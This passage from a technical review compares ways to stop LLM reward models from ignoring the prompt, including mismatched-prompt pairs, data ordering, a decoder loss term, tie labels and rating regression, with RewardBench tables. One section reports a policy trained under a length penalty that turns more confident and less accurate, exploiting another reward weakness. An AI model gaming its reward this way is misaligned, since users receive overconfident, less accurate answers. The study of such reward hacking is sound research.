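| Mao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Bradley-Terry | 300,000 | 66 → 70 | +3 | +5 | +1 |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Bradley-Terry | SHP only | 63 → 67 | +6 | +8 | +2 |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Bradley-Terry | SHP only | 55 → 58 | +4 | +3 | −1 |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Bradley-Terry | 70,000 | 83.1 → 84.4 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
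| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Bradley-Terry | 70,000 | 75.5 → 75.5 | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Pairwise | 60,000 | 81.2 → 82.5 | +7.4 | −2.8 | +1.4 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Bradley-Terry | 60,000 | 79.1 → 83.5 | +10.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Pairwise | 60,000 | 78.2 → 82.0 | +12.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Bradley-Terry | 60,000 | 72.7 → 78.2 | +13.4 | +4.4 | +3.3 |
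| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Pairwise | 60,000 | 53.8 → 66.2 | +10.4 | +5.6 | +32.6 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Bradley-Terry | 60,000 | 65.5 → 67.0 | +11.1 | −0.1 | −5.9 |

Chat Hard is the only one of the three categories whose score rises in every comparison. Safety and Reasoning each fall in four. This is what one would expect if the added pairs mainly affect tests that resemble them, or tests where the wrong answer is more attractive than the right one.

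The largest gain in the table, 12.5 points for the small pairwise model, is weak evidence about artifacts. The ordinary model in that row is right on only 46.7% of Reasoning pairs, which is below chance, so its training probably failed. The RRM was trained on about three and a half times as many pairs, and the extra training may have been enough to avoid the same failure.

Variation between seeds is small enough for most of the other gains to be real. Over three runs of the Gemma-2-9B pairwise model, Srivastava and colleagues found that the average score had a standard deviation of 0.56 points for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the RRM, compared with a gain of 1.3. For the Bradley-Terry versions, the deviations were 0.68 and 0.26, compared with a gain of 4.3. Scores in single categories vary more. For example, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's Safety score has a deviation of 3.6 points,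 about the size of the RRM's gain in that category. Mao and colleagues also ran three seeds. On the 300,000 pairs, they found deviations of 2 and 3 points for the ordinary models' averages and 1 point for the RRMs'.

### Why Safety and Reasoning moved in opposite directions

Lu and colleagues found nearly the reverse of the original pattern. In their nine-billion-parameter model, the Safety score fell from 89.73% to 80.95% and the Reasoning score rose from 82.88% to 91.40%.

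| Gemma-2-9B reward model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Liu and colleagues | 51.54 | 78.54 | 94.58 | 80.61 |
| Ordinary, Lu and colleagues | 63.37 | 89.73 | 82.88 | 83.09 |
| RRM, Liu and colleagues | 65.57 | 83.90 | 90.62 | 84.15 |
| RRM, Lu and colleagues | 67.98 | 80.95 | 91.40 | 84.38 |

The two ordinary models differ by 11 to 12 points in each of the three categories, while the two RRMs differ by at most 3. Both groups ended up with much the same reward model, and the changes have opposite signs because the groups' ordinary models were very different. Whether RRM appears to improve or harm Safety therefore depends as much on the baseline as on the method.

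The added pairs may pull different models toward similar behaviour because they make up most of the training data, about 70% in the original experiment. The original pairs still affect performance. The Gemma-2-9B RRMs that Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback reach only 73 to 75% on Safety, possibly because their training data included no sources built for safety training.

Lu and colleagues also report an average weighted by the number of pairs in each category. On that measure the RRM scores 85.93% and the ordinary model 83.22%, but Reasoning, where the RRM gains a lot, has 1,431 of the 2,985 pairs and so gets nearly half of the weight. The plain average, which is comparable with the original paper's, rises by only 1.3 points. For the two-billion-parameter model, the weighted average rises from 72.46% to 75.51%, while the plain average goes from 75.50% to 75.51%.

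Lu and colleagues' handling of ties may explain part of the fall in Safety. They apply a squared penalty to the score gap in neutral pairs, which reduces the largest gaps most. An ordinary model that gets almost 90% of the Safety pairs right probably gives refusals and harmful answers very different scores. When such a pair appears as a tie under an unrelated prompt, the penalty sharply reduces that difference. Tie handling can't be the whole explanation, because Srivastava and colleagues' pairwise version on Gemma-2-9B also lost 2.8 points on Safety, and a pairwise model doesn't need such a penalty. Mao and colleagues don't specify how their Bradley-Terry RRMs treat ties, and Safety improved in all four.

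The type of reward model may matter too. Only Srivastava and colleagues ran both Bradley-Terry and pairwise models on the same data. Excluding the small pairwise model that failed, the Bradley-Terry models improved more from the added pairs, with gains of 4.3 points against 1.3 on Gemma-2-9B and 5.5 against 3.9 on Qwen. This fits the theory, since only a pairwise model could in principle memorise the non-contextual pairs without using the prompt. But the Bradley-Terry models also started lower and had more room to improve.

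Data size has no visible effect on the size of the gain, but it varies together with the type of model, the source of the data and the treatment of ties, so these papers can't isolate its effect. None of the comparisons gives the ordinary model the same number of training steps as the model trained with mismatched pairs. Liu and colleagues found that one pass through the data worked best, so more passes over the same pairs probably wouldn't close the gap between the two models, though extra pairs of some other kind might.

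### Rewording, safety and answer quality in the re-runs

A reward model that has learned to ignore irrelevant features should handle rewording better. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench pairs in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors and inserting irrelevant text. They rebuilt the benchmark from its published description because its creators hadn't released it. The pairwise RRM scored 64.68% and the ordinary model 59.97%. The Bradley-Terry versions scored 65.69% and 61.48%, respectively.

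Accuracy fell by 21 points from the unaltered pairs to the reworded ones for the ordinary pairwise model and by 18 for the pairwise RRM, so the RRM was more robust to rewording. Both Bradley-Terry models, however, lost about 18 points, so the Bradley-Terry RRM did better on reworded pairs only because it did better on the originals.

The evidence that the RRM improves answers is weaker than the evidence that it improves accuracy. Mao and colleagues used their SHP-trained reward models to guide Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With DPO, the RRM raised the length-controlled win rate from 30.5% to 39.5% and the plain win rate from 38.8% to 40.9%. MT-Bench scores rose from 7.83 to 8.35 in the first turn and from 6.51 to 7.46 in the second. With best-of-4, the length-controlled rate rose by 2 points, but the plain rate fell from 42.5% to 38.4%. With best-of-32, the length-controlled rate rose from 35.8% to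 41.1%, and the plain rate barely changed. As in the original experiment, the RRM looks much better when the benchmark corrects for length.

Srivastava and colleagues provide an indirect comparison of the ordinary reward model and the RRM, which shows almost no difference. Each model picked from up to 32 answers to every RewardBench prompt, and GPT-4 compared its picks with those of Srivastava and colleagues' own reward model. With 32 candidates, the ordinary model's picks won 21.88% of the comparisons and lost 44.79%, while the RRM's won 22.01% and lost 45.46%. They describe no length correction, so if the RRM chose shorter answers of equal quality, the results may not reflect that.

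The same paper includes results on WildGuardTest, a test of harmful requests. When choosing between two answers, the ordinary reward model chose a harmful one for 32.8% of harmful prompts and the RRM for 32.5%. With 32 answers to choose from, the figures rose to 42.1% and 41.7%. Refusal rates on harmless prompts were also similar, at 5.8% and 6.3%. Training on mismatched pairs did almost nothing to prevent the rise in harmful choices when there were more answers to choose from.

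### When removing one bias strengthens another

A method that removes a preference for length can still leave the policy worse off if training then exploits some other weakness of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrate this with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, using a Skywork reward model and subtracting $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens:

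$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

The experiments used four seeds at each of three penalty weights, $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. It also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused both changes.

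Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler mechanism could produce the same result. Caveats take up tokens, so a policy penalized for every token will drop them. At $\lambda = 8$, a 300-token answer loses 24 points, which is a strong incentive to cut anything optional. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have concluded that the fix worked.

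They classify the possible outcomes by what happens to the true quality of the policy's answers and to the spurious features that the fix didn't target.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

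They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test answer. For example, suppose a fix measures how reward rises with length on a test set and then subtracts that trend. The corrected reward will have no length trend on that test set, by construction. But the trained policy writes different answers, and among those the corrected reward may still depend on length, or may depend more on something else. RewardBench is a fixed set of answers, so the gains in the 14 comparisons above can't rule out substitution.

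A length penalty targets a single feature, whereas the non-contextual pairs, before filtering, balance every feature of the answers at once, including confident wording. This leaves a policy fewer biases to exploit, but the reward model can still learn from the original pairs to favour a confident tone in on-topic answers.

To check whether a fix has replaced one bias with another, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing it with at least two starting policies, under best-of-n or further training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness. They surveyed 30 published bias fixes and found none with enough reported results to establish success. Liu and colleagues do examine the answers of optimised policies. The answers became shorter and were judged to be better, which is evidence against overcorrection. But they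 didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or factual accuracy, so their results fit a clean success and the growth of another bias equally well.

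## Other ways to make the reward depend on the prompt

A developer can also make a reward model use the prompt without labelling responses from other prompts as preferred or rejected. The alternatives change which ordinary pairs the model trains on, add a term to the loss that measures how well the response fits the prompt, or replace preference labels with ratings. Some still use mismatched prompts, but for measurement or to create pairs labelled as ties.

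### Training first on the pairs that a shortcut gets wrong

Mao and colleagues use wrong prompts to measure a reward model while it trains, then use the measurements to decide which pairs to train on next. They don't add any pairs to the data.

They measure each pair's prompt-free gap as the value of $d$ at which $\sigma(\text{gap} - d)$ averages one half over prompts. This average preference falls steadily as $d$ rises, so a binary search can find the solution. The search starts with an interval that contains the solution and tests the midpoint, then keeps the upper half of the interval if the average is above one half and the lower half if it is below.

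Suppose the preferred response's reward is 6 higher than the rejected response's under the original prompt and 1 lower under each of three unrelated prompts, with equal weights. If all rewards lie between −4 and 4, the gap must lie between −8 and 8, so the search starts with that interval.

| Shift tried | Average preference for the winner | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.451 | −8 to 0 |
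| −4 | 0.964 | −4 to 0 |
| −2 | 0.798 | −2 to 0 |
| −1 | 0.625 | −1 to 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.533 | −0.5 to 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.490 | −0.5 to −0.25 |
| −0.375 | 0.511 | −0.375 to −0.25 |

A few more steps give $d \approx -0.31$. Averaged over prompts, the model scores the loser slightly higher than the winner. The prompt-related part of the winner's lead under its own prompt is 6.31 points.

The plain average of the four gaps is 0.75 because one large gap outweighs three small ones in the other direction. It would be wrong to conclude from this average that the model prefers the winner whatever the prompt.

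During training, Mao and colleagues draw pairs at random and compute $d$ for each with the current reward model. A pair with $d$ below a threshold goes into the next batch, and a pair above it goes back into the dataset. After each update, they divide the latest values of $d$ into a low and a high cluster and move the threshold $\lambda$ toward the boundary $\hat\lambda$ between them:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \alpha\lambda_t + (1-\alpha)\hat\lambda_t$$

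The constant $\alpha$ controls how slowly the threshold moves. Each pair can go back only a limited number of times, so a pair whose $d$ stays high may never contribute to training.

A low $d$ means the model, without seeing the prompt, prefers the winner only weakly or prefers the loser. If longer answers usually win, many low-$d$ pairs will have a shorter winner, and training on them weakens the preference for length. A high $d$ means a shortcut already favours the winner. Training on that pair would either change little, because the gap is already large, or strengthen the shortcut.

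### Two tests with planted problems

Mao and colleagues first tested the method with a one-billion-parameter Llama model on two altered versions of SHP, the Reddit dataset. In one version, the winner was longer in 80% of pairs. The other also contained copies of half the SHP pairs, with an added request for the shortest or longest possible answer that made the original loser the winner.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

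| Training data | Order | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% longer winners | Random | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| 80% longer winners | Low $d$ first | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Original pairs only | Random | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| With reversed copies | Random | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| With reversed copies | Low $d$ first | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |

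On the length-biased data, the ordinary model quickly developed a prompt-free preference for longer answers. Training on low-$d$ pairs first kept the prompt-free gaps small and raised the average score by 5.2 points. The score on Chat Hard, the category where mismatched pairs help most consistently, barely improved and stayed far below 50%.

The ordinary model learned to prefer the answers that had originally lost, regardless of the prompt, even though the reversed copies should in theory force a model to use the prompt. Mao and colleagues explain that length alone determines the labels on the reversed copies, which makes them easier to learn than the originals. Reversing a label under a new prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a small model will learn the intended rule.

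The new order recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by adding the reversed copies, partly because it gave priority to the original pairs. The final score was no better than the score from training on the originals alone. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the new order protects against misleading data than that it improves how the model uses the prompt.

### Results and limits of data ordering

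The results on ordinary data are stronger. With 300,000 pairs, Mao and colleagues raised the RewardBench average from 0.72 to 0.82 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.66 to 0.75 for Mistral-7B. Both averages are 0.05 higher than those of the RRMs they trained on the same data. The Llama model's safety score rose from 0.67 to 0.81, so holding back high-$d$ pairs did not prevent it from learning to prefer safe answers.

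A Llama-3-8B reward model trained this way on SHP also selected better answers from 32 candidates for each AlpacaEval-2 prompt. The length-controlled win rate rose from 35.8% with the ordinary model to 44.7%, and the plain win rate from 45.1% to 48.3%. The RRM had raised only the length-controlled rate.

Data ordering can't help if the dataset contains no counterexamples to the shortcut. For example, if the longer answer won every pair, there would be no pairs with a shorter winner to train on first. Mismatched pairs can supply such counterexamples, at least when they compare an on-topic answer with an off-topic one.

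The measurement can also miss a preference that appears only among on-topic answers. Suppose the winner leads by 2 under its own prompt because it is longer, but has no lead under three unrelated prompts. With equal weights, $d$ is only 0.44, so most of the length bias counts as prompt-related. Giving the pair's own prompt more weight raises $d$ but also makes legitimate prompt-related preferences look prompt-free.

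If the developer has the language model that wrote the answers, Mao and colleagues recommend using it to calculate the weights instead of fixing them in advance.

The method assumes that the prompt-free and prompt-related parts add together. In a simulation, Mao and colleagues instead multiplied a quality score by the answer's relative length. This made the estimated $d$ inaccurate, but most pairs with a shorter winner still had lower values than the rest, so the ordering remained useful.

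The main drawback is the extra scoring. Measuring a pair under $K$ prompts takes $2K$ scores, although the binary search can reuse them at every step. Training on a pair takes about as much computation as six scores, so even three prompts would roughly double the computation per pair, not counting the pairs that the method measures and sends back.

### Predicting the prompt from the answer

Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, measures whether an answer contains enough information to recover its prompt. It trains a separate decoder to predict the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt inside a language model, from the answer. If the prediction is close, the answer probably reflects what the prompt asked for.

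The decoder's input comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a small set of active features. Lu and colleagues pass each answer through one built for Llama-3-8B and keep the 192 strongest features, $u$. The decoder is a single linear layer that predicts the prompt embedding $x$, and its squared error is the answer's score:

$$s(u,x) = \lVert \hat L u + \hat b - x \rVert^2$$

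A low error means a good fit. The training data consists of 20,000 prompts, each with one original answer and three more written by three large language models. The four answers to a prompt should share its subject and purpose but differ in style, so fitting one decoder to all of them encourages it to use what they have in common.

To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues rewrote 300 preferred answers to be longer or more flattering without changing the facts. The decoder trained on several answers per prompt had a lower error on the original than on the rewrite 87.7% of the time. With one answer per prompt, the figure was 79.3% for 20,000 prompts and 83.3% for 80,000, so adding answers to each prompt helped more than adding prompts.

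The decoder favoured the preferred answer in 48.7% of pairs, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that the error adds information that the labels don't contain. It also means that the error is a poor measure of quality among ordinary answers. The decoder may recover a question even from an incorrect answer to it.

### Adding the decoder's error to the loss

The loss for each pair adds the difference in errors to the reward gap, inside the sigmoid:

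$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the winner and loser, $s_w$ and $s_l$ are their errors, and $k$ sets the strength of the extra term. If the winner fits the prompt better, the term is negative and the model needs a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. For example, at a reward gap of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.27 without the extra term. The magnitude rises to 0.50 if the term is −1 and falls to 0.12 if it is +1.

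With enough data and a flexible enough model, training with the modified loss produces a reward model that outputs the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error. A developer could instead subtract the same penalty from an ordinary reward model's scores, but would then need the decoder for every answer.

Refusals are a problem for this method because a safe refusal often reveals less about a harmful request than an answer that complies does. Lu and colleagues therefore set the extra term to zero whenever the winner's error exceeds the loser's by more than 0.005. They apply this rule to all pairs, not just those involving safety, and it affects about 7% of the training pairs.

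Their nine-billion-parameter Gemma model scored a weighted average of 86.83% on RewardBench, compared with 83.22% for the ordinary model and 85.93% for the RRM. Its unweighted average was 85.42%, compared with 83.09% for the ordinary model. Their two-billion-parameter model also had a higher unweighted average than the ordinary model (76.63% against 75.50%), but its weighted average was lower than the RRM's (74.54% against 75.51%).

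Despite the threshold, safety accuracy fell from 89.73% to 88.24% in the larger model and from 83.24% to 79.05% in the smaller one. These drops are much smaller than those of the RRMs trained on the same data.

The test most relevant to prompt use compares two long rewrites of the same answer, one on topic and one that drifts slightly off topic. On helpfulness prompts, the ordinary nine-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the model with the decoder term. When the test compared long and short versions with the same content, accuracy was 24.6% without the decoder term and 48.0% with it, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect. Only about 100 answers came from the helpfulness data, so each figure is uncertain by almost ten points in either direction.

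The effect on selected answers was small. With eight candidates per prompt, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%, while the plain win rate stayed at 40.99%.

The decoder trains in less than an hour on one consumer graphics card, but choosing $k$ is harder. Lu and colleagues use 64,000 for the larger model and apply the term only after the first epoch. If the errors in the loss and the 0.005 threshold are in the same units, a difference equal to the threshold would change the reward gap by 320 points. Anyone repeating the method should check the units and choose $k$ from the spread of errors in their own data.

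### Ties under an irrelevant prompt

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, keeps only one of the two kinds of mismatched pair, the ties between irrelevant answers. It replaces the other kind, the non-contextual pairs, with pairs in which a language model has rewritten an answer to change one quality.

The ties partly offset side effects of this rewriting. Making an answer less accurate might also make it shorter, so a reward model trained on the rewritten pair could learn to prefer longer answers. Labelling the same two answers as a tie under an unrelated prompt counteracts that preference.

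Srivastava and colleagues compared these ties with two alternatives that keep the answers under the right prompt:

- They paraphrased an answer and labelled the two versions a tie.
- They rewrote the losing answer to match the winner's quality while keeping the loser's style, then labelled it a tie with the winner.

Both alternatives could teach a model to ignore style when comparing on-topic answers, which irrelevant prompts cannot do directly. But they depend on a rewrite that changes only what the developer intended, while moving two existing answers to another prompt needs no rewriting.

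The model did better with each of the three kinds of tie than without ties. Irrelevant-prompt ties gave the highest RewardBench average and Chat Hard score. Ties that matched the winner's quality gave the best results on the reworded pairs in reWordBench, which makes sense because they directly train the model to ignore style changes in relevant answers.

The ablation doesn't show how well irrelevant-prompt ties work alone, because every version tested also includes the pairs with one quality changed. The full method raised the Gemma-2-9B pairwise model's average from 81.22% to 87.84% and the Bradley-Terry version's from 79.14% to 85.46%. The pairwise model's Safety score rose from 77.48% to 87.14%, so the benefit of the rewritten pairs evidently outweighed any harm from labelling safe and unsafe answers as ties.

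Crome, which has no non-contextual pairs, scored lower than the RRM on Chat Hard in three of six comparisons. This is weak evidence that those pairs help a reward model reject wrong answers written for another instruction.

The rewritten pairs take more work to produce than the ties. Srivastava and colleagues first generated about ten times as many rewritten pairs as there were original ones, then filtered them. Scores also depend on the rewriting model. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B lowered the pairwise RewardBench average from 87.84% to 85.15% and the reWordBench score from 72.71% to 67.90%.

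### Learning from ratings

Some datasets give each answer a numerical rating, and a reward model can learn to predict it. Suppose a prompt has $n$ answers with rewards $r_j$ and ratings $h_j$, and let $e_j = r_j - h_j$. The average squared error then has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + (\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

The first part compares answers to the same prompt. The second matches the prompt's average reward to its average rating, so it constrains the prompt offset that Bradley-Terry training leaves free.

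Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on the same 6,667 ordinary HelpSteer2 pairs, using regression for some and the Bradley-Terry loss for others. At 1.7 billion parameters, the mismatch margin for random prompts averaged 2.75 standard deviations for regression and 2.00 for Bradley-Terry. The lowest of the five regression runs (2.49) was above the highest Bradley-Terry run (2.25).

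Part of the difference comes from the training settings, which they had tuned separately for each loss, but regression had the larger margin under both sets. With the settings chosen for Bradley-Terry, the margin was 2.40 for regression and 2.00 for Bradley-Terry. With those chosen for regression, it was 2.75 for regression and 2.06 for Bradley-Terry.

Some of the remaining difference between the two models' margins arises because the margins are measured against the overall spread of scores, which includes differences between prompts. Those differences account for about 54% of the variance in the Bradley-Terry model's scores, compared with 33% for the regression model. Measured against the spread within prompts, the margins are roughly 3.4 and 2.9, and the difference between them shrinks from 0.75 to about 0.4.

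Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained several variants, which help show what produces the larger margin.

| Training target | Margin, 1.7B | Margin, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, winner only | 2.00 | 1.88 | 75% | 73% |
| Bradley-Terry with the rating difference | 2.60 | 2.34 | 75% | 73% |
| Regression on ratings | 2.75 | 2.51 | 74% | 69% |
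| Regression on the rating difference | 2.38 | 2.30 | 77% | 72% |
| Regression with shuffled pair averages | 2.91 | 2.20 | 76% | 70% |
| Regression on 1 for winners and 0 for losers | 1.95 | 0.71 | 75% | 65% |

Squared error alone does not produce a large margin. When the target was 1 or 0, the margin was no better than Bradley-Terry's at the larger size and much worse at the smaller one. Every target that used the size of the rating differences gave a larger average margin than ordinary Bradley-Terry. The prompt averages didn't need to be correct, since shuffling them between pairs still gave a large margin.

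This may be because ratings distinguish serious failures from minor ones. A preference label is the same whether the rejected response ignores the question or is only slightly less clear. A rating can be much lower for the response that ignores the question, which gives the reward model a stronger training signal to detect that failure.

Still, regression doesn't force a model to use the prompt, because the model could memorise each answer's rating, just as a Bradley-Terry model could memorise which answers won.

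Larger margins also don't necessarily lead to better answers. When the 1.7-billion-parameter models chose the best of four answers to each HelpSteer prompt, the regression model's choices were rated only 0.016 points higher than the Bradley-Terry model's on a scale from 0 to 4 (interval −0.021 to 0.055). When the models chose the best 30% of answers across all prompts, the average rating was 3.22 for regression and 3.04 for Bradley-Terry. Training on ratings therefore has a clearer benefit for filtering a dataset than for best-of-n.

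Ratings are also noisy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that the average rating from three HelpSteer2 raters has a reliability of 0.73, where 1 would mean no random error. Estimates for a single rater range from 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the method.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

People could also compare answers to different prompts directly. If a person says that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is better than answer $y'$ to prompt $x'$, Bradley-Terry training would use the gap

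$$[a(x)-a(x')] + [b(y)-b(y')] + [m(x,y)-m(x',y')]$$

Such comparisons would make scores for different prompts more comparable, because the offset $a$ would no longer cancel. But they wouldn't require the model to use the prompt, since $b$ could still explain which answer won.

Comparing two prompts for the same answer would remove $b$. For example, a person could judge whether "Soak it in diluted bleach, then wash it hot" better answers the question about wine on white cotton or the one about wine on wool. A second comparison, using an answer that suits wool better, would stop the model from scoring every answer to the cotton question higher. Human judges could also mark an answer as suitable for both prompts, which would avoid the wrong labels that similar donors can cause.

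According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, the released model WildReward-8B was trained on signs of user satisfaction in conversations so that its scores would be comparable across prompts. The 30% of HelpSteer answers it scored highest had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the six core models, so training for comparability gave it no clear advantage on this test.

Removing offsets after training can make selection worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took each prompt's average score on a separate set of reference answers and subtracted it from the scores of that prompt's answers. This didn't change the ranking within any prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected HelpSteer answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points in all six core models. The offsets evidently helped identify which prompts had good answers, even in models trained only on preferences.

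### Editing a trained reward model

A developer may prefer to edit an existing reward model rather than train a new one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite *HARVE* (2026), whose title describes "reward-head vector editing", among studies that use reward gaps to test for prompt mismatch. The reward head is the network's final layer, and in many reward models it computes the score as $w \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $w$ is a list of weights.

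If a unit direction $v$ in $h$ tracks an artifact, a developer can remove its direct contribution without retraining the network by replacing $w$ with $w - (w \cdot v)v$. But this also removes any useful quality that lies along the same direction, and it can't add information about the prompt that $h$ doesn't already contain.

### Choosing a method

Data ordering is the strongest candidate for a developer who has only preference pairs and can do the extra scoring. It beat the RRM on the same data for both base models in the main experiment, though the group that designed it ran the comparison. Ratings are worth using if the dataset already includes them, especially for selecting data across many prompts.

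The decoder is better suited to a reward model that tolerates off-topic drift, but it needs careful tuning and separate safety tests. Crome's ties are easy to add to other methods, but its full scores also depend on a capable rewriting model.

The RewardBench gains below aren't directly comparable because the papers use different base models and training data. At seven to nine billion parameters, the ordinary reward models' average scores range from 66% to 83%, so some methods have much more room to improve than others.

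| Method | What it needs | Result, ordinary model → method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data ordering, Mao and colleagues | Scores under several wrong prompts throughout training | RewardBench: 72 → 82% (Llama-3-8B), 66 → 75% (Mistral-7B) | Needs counterexamples in the original data |
| Decoder term, Lu and colleagues | A sparse autoencoder and several answers per prompt to train the decoder | RewardBench: 83.1 → 85.4% (Gemma-2-9B) | Can favour relevant but false or unsafe answers |
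| Irrelevant-prompt ties and rewritten pairs, Srivastava and colleagues | A language model to rewrite answers | RewardBench: 81.2 → 87.8% (Gemma-2-9B, pairwise) | The benefit of the ties alone is unknown |
| Regression on ratings, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski | A rating for every answer | Mismatch margin: 2.00 → 2.75 (Qwen3-1.7B) | No clear gain when choosing among answers to one prompt |
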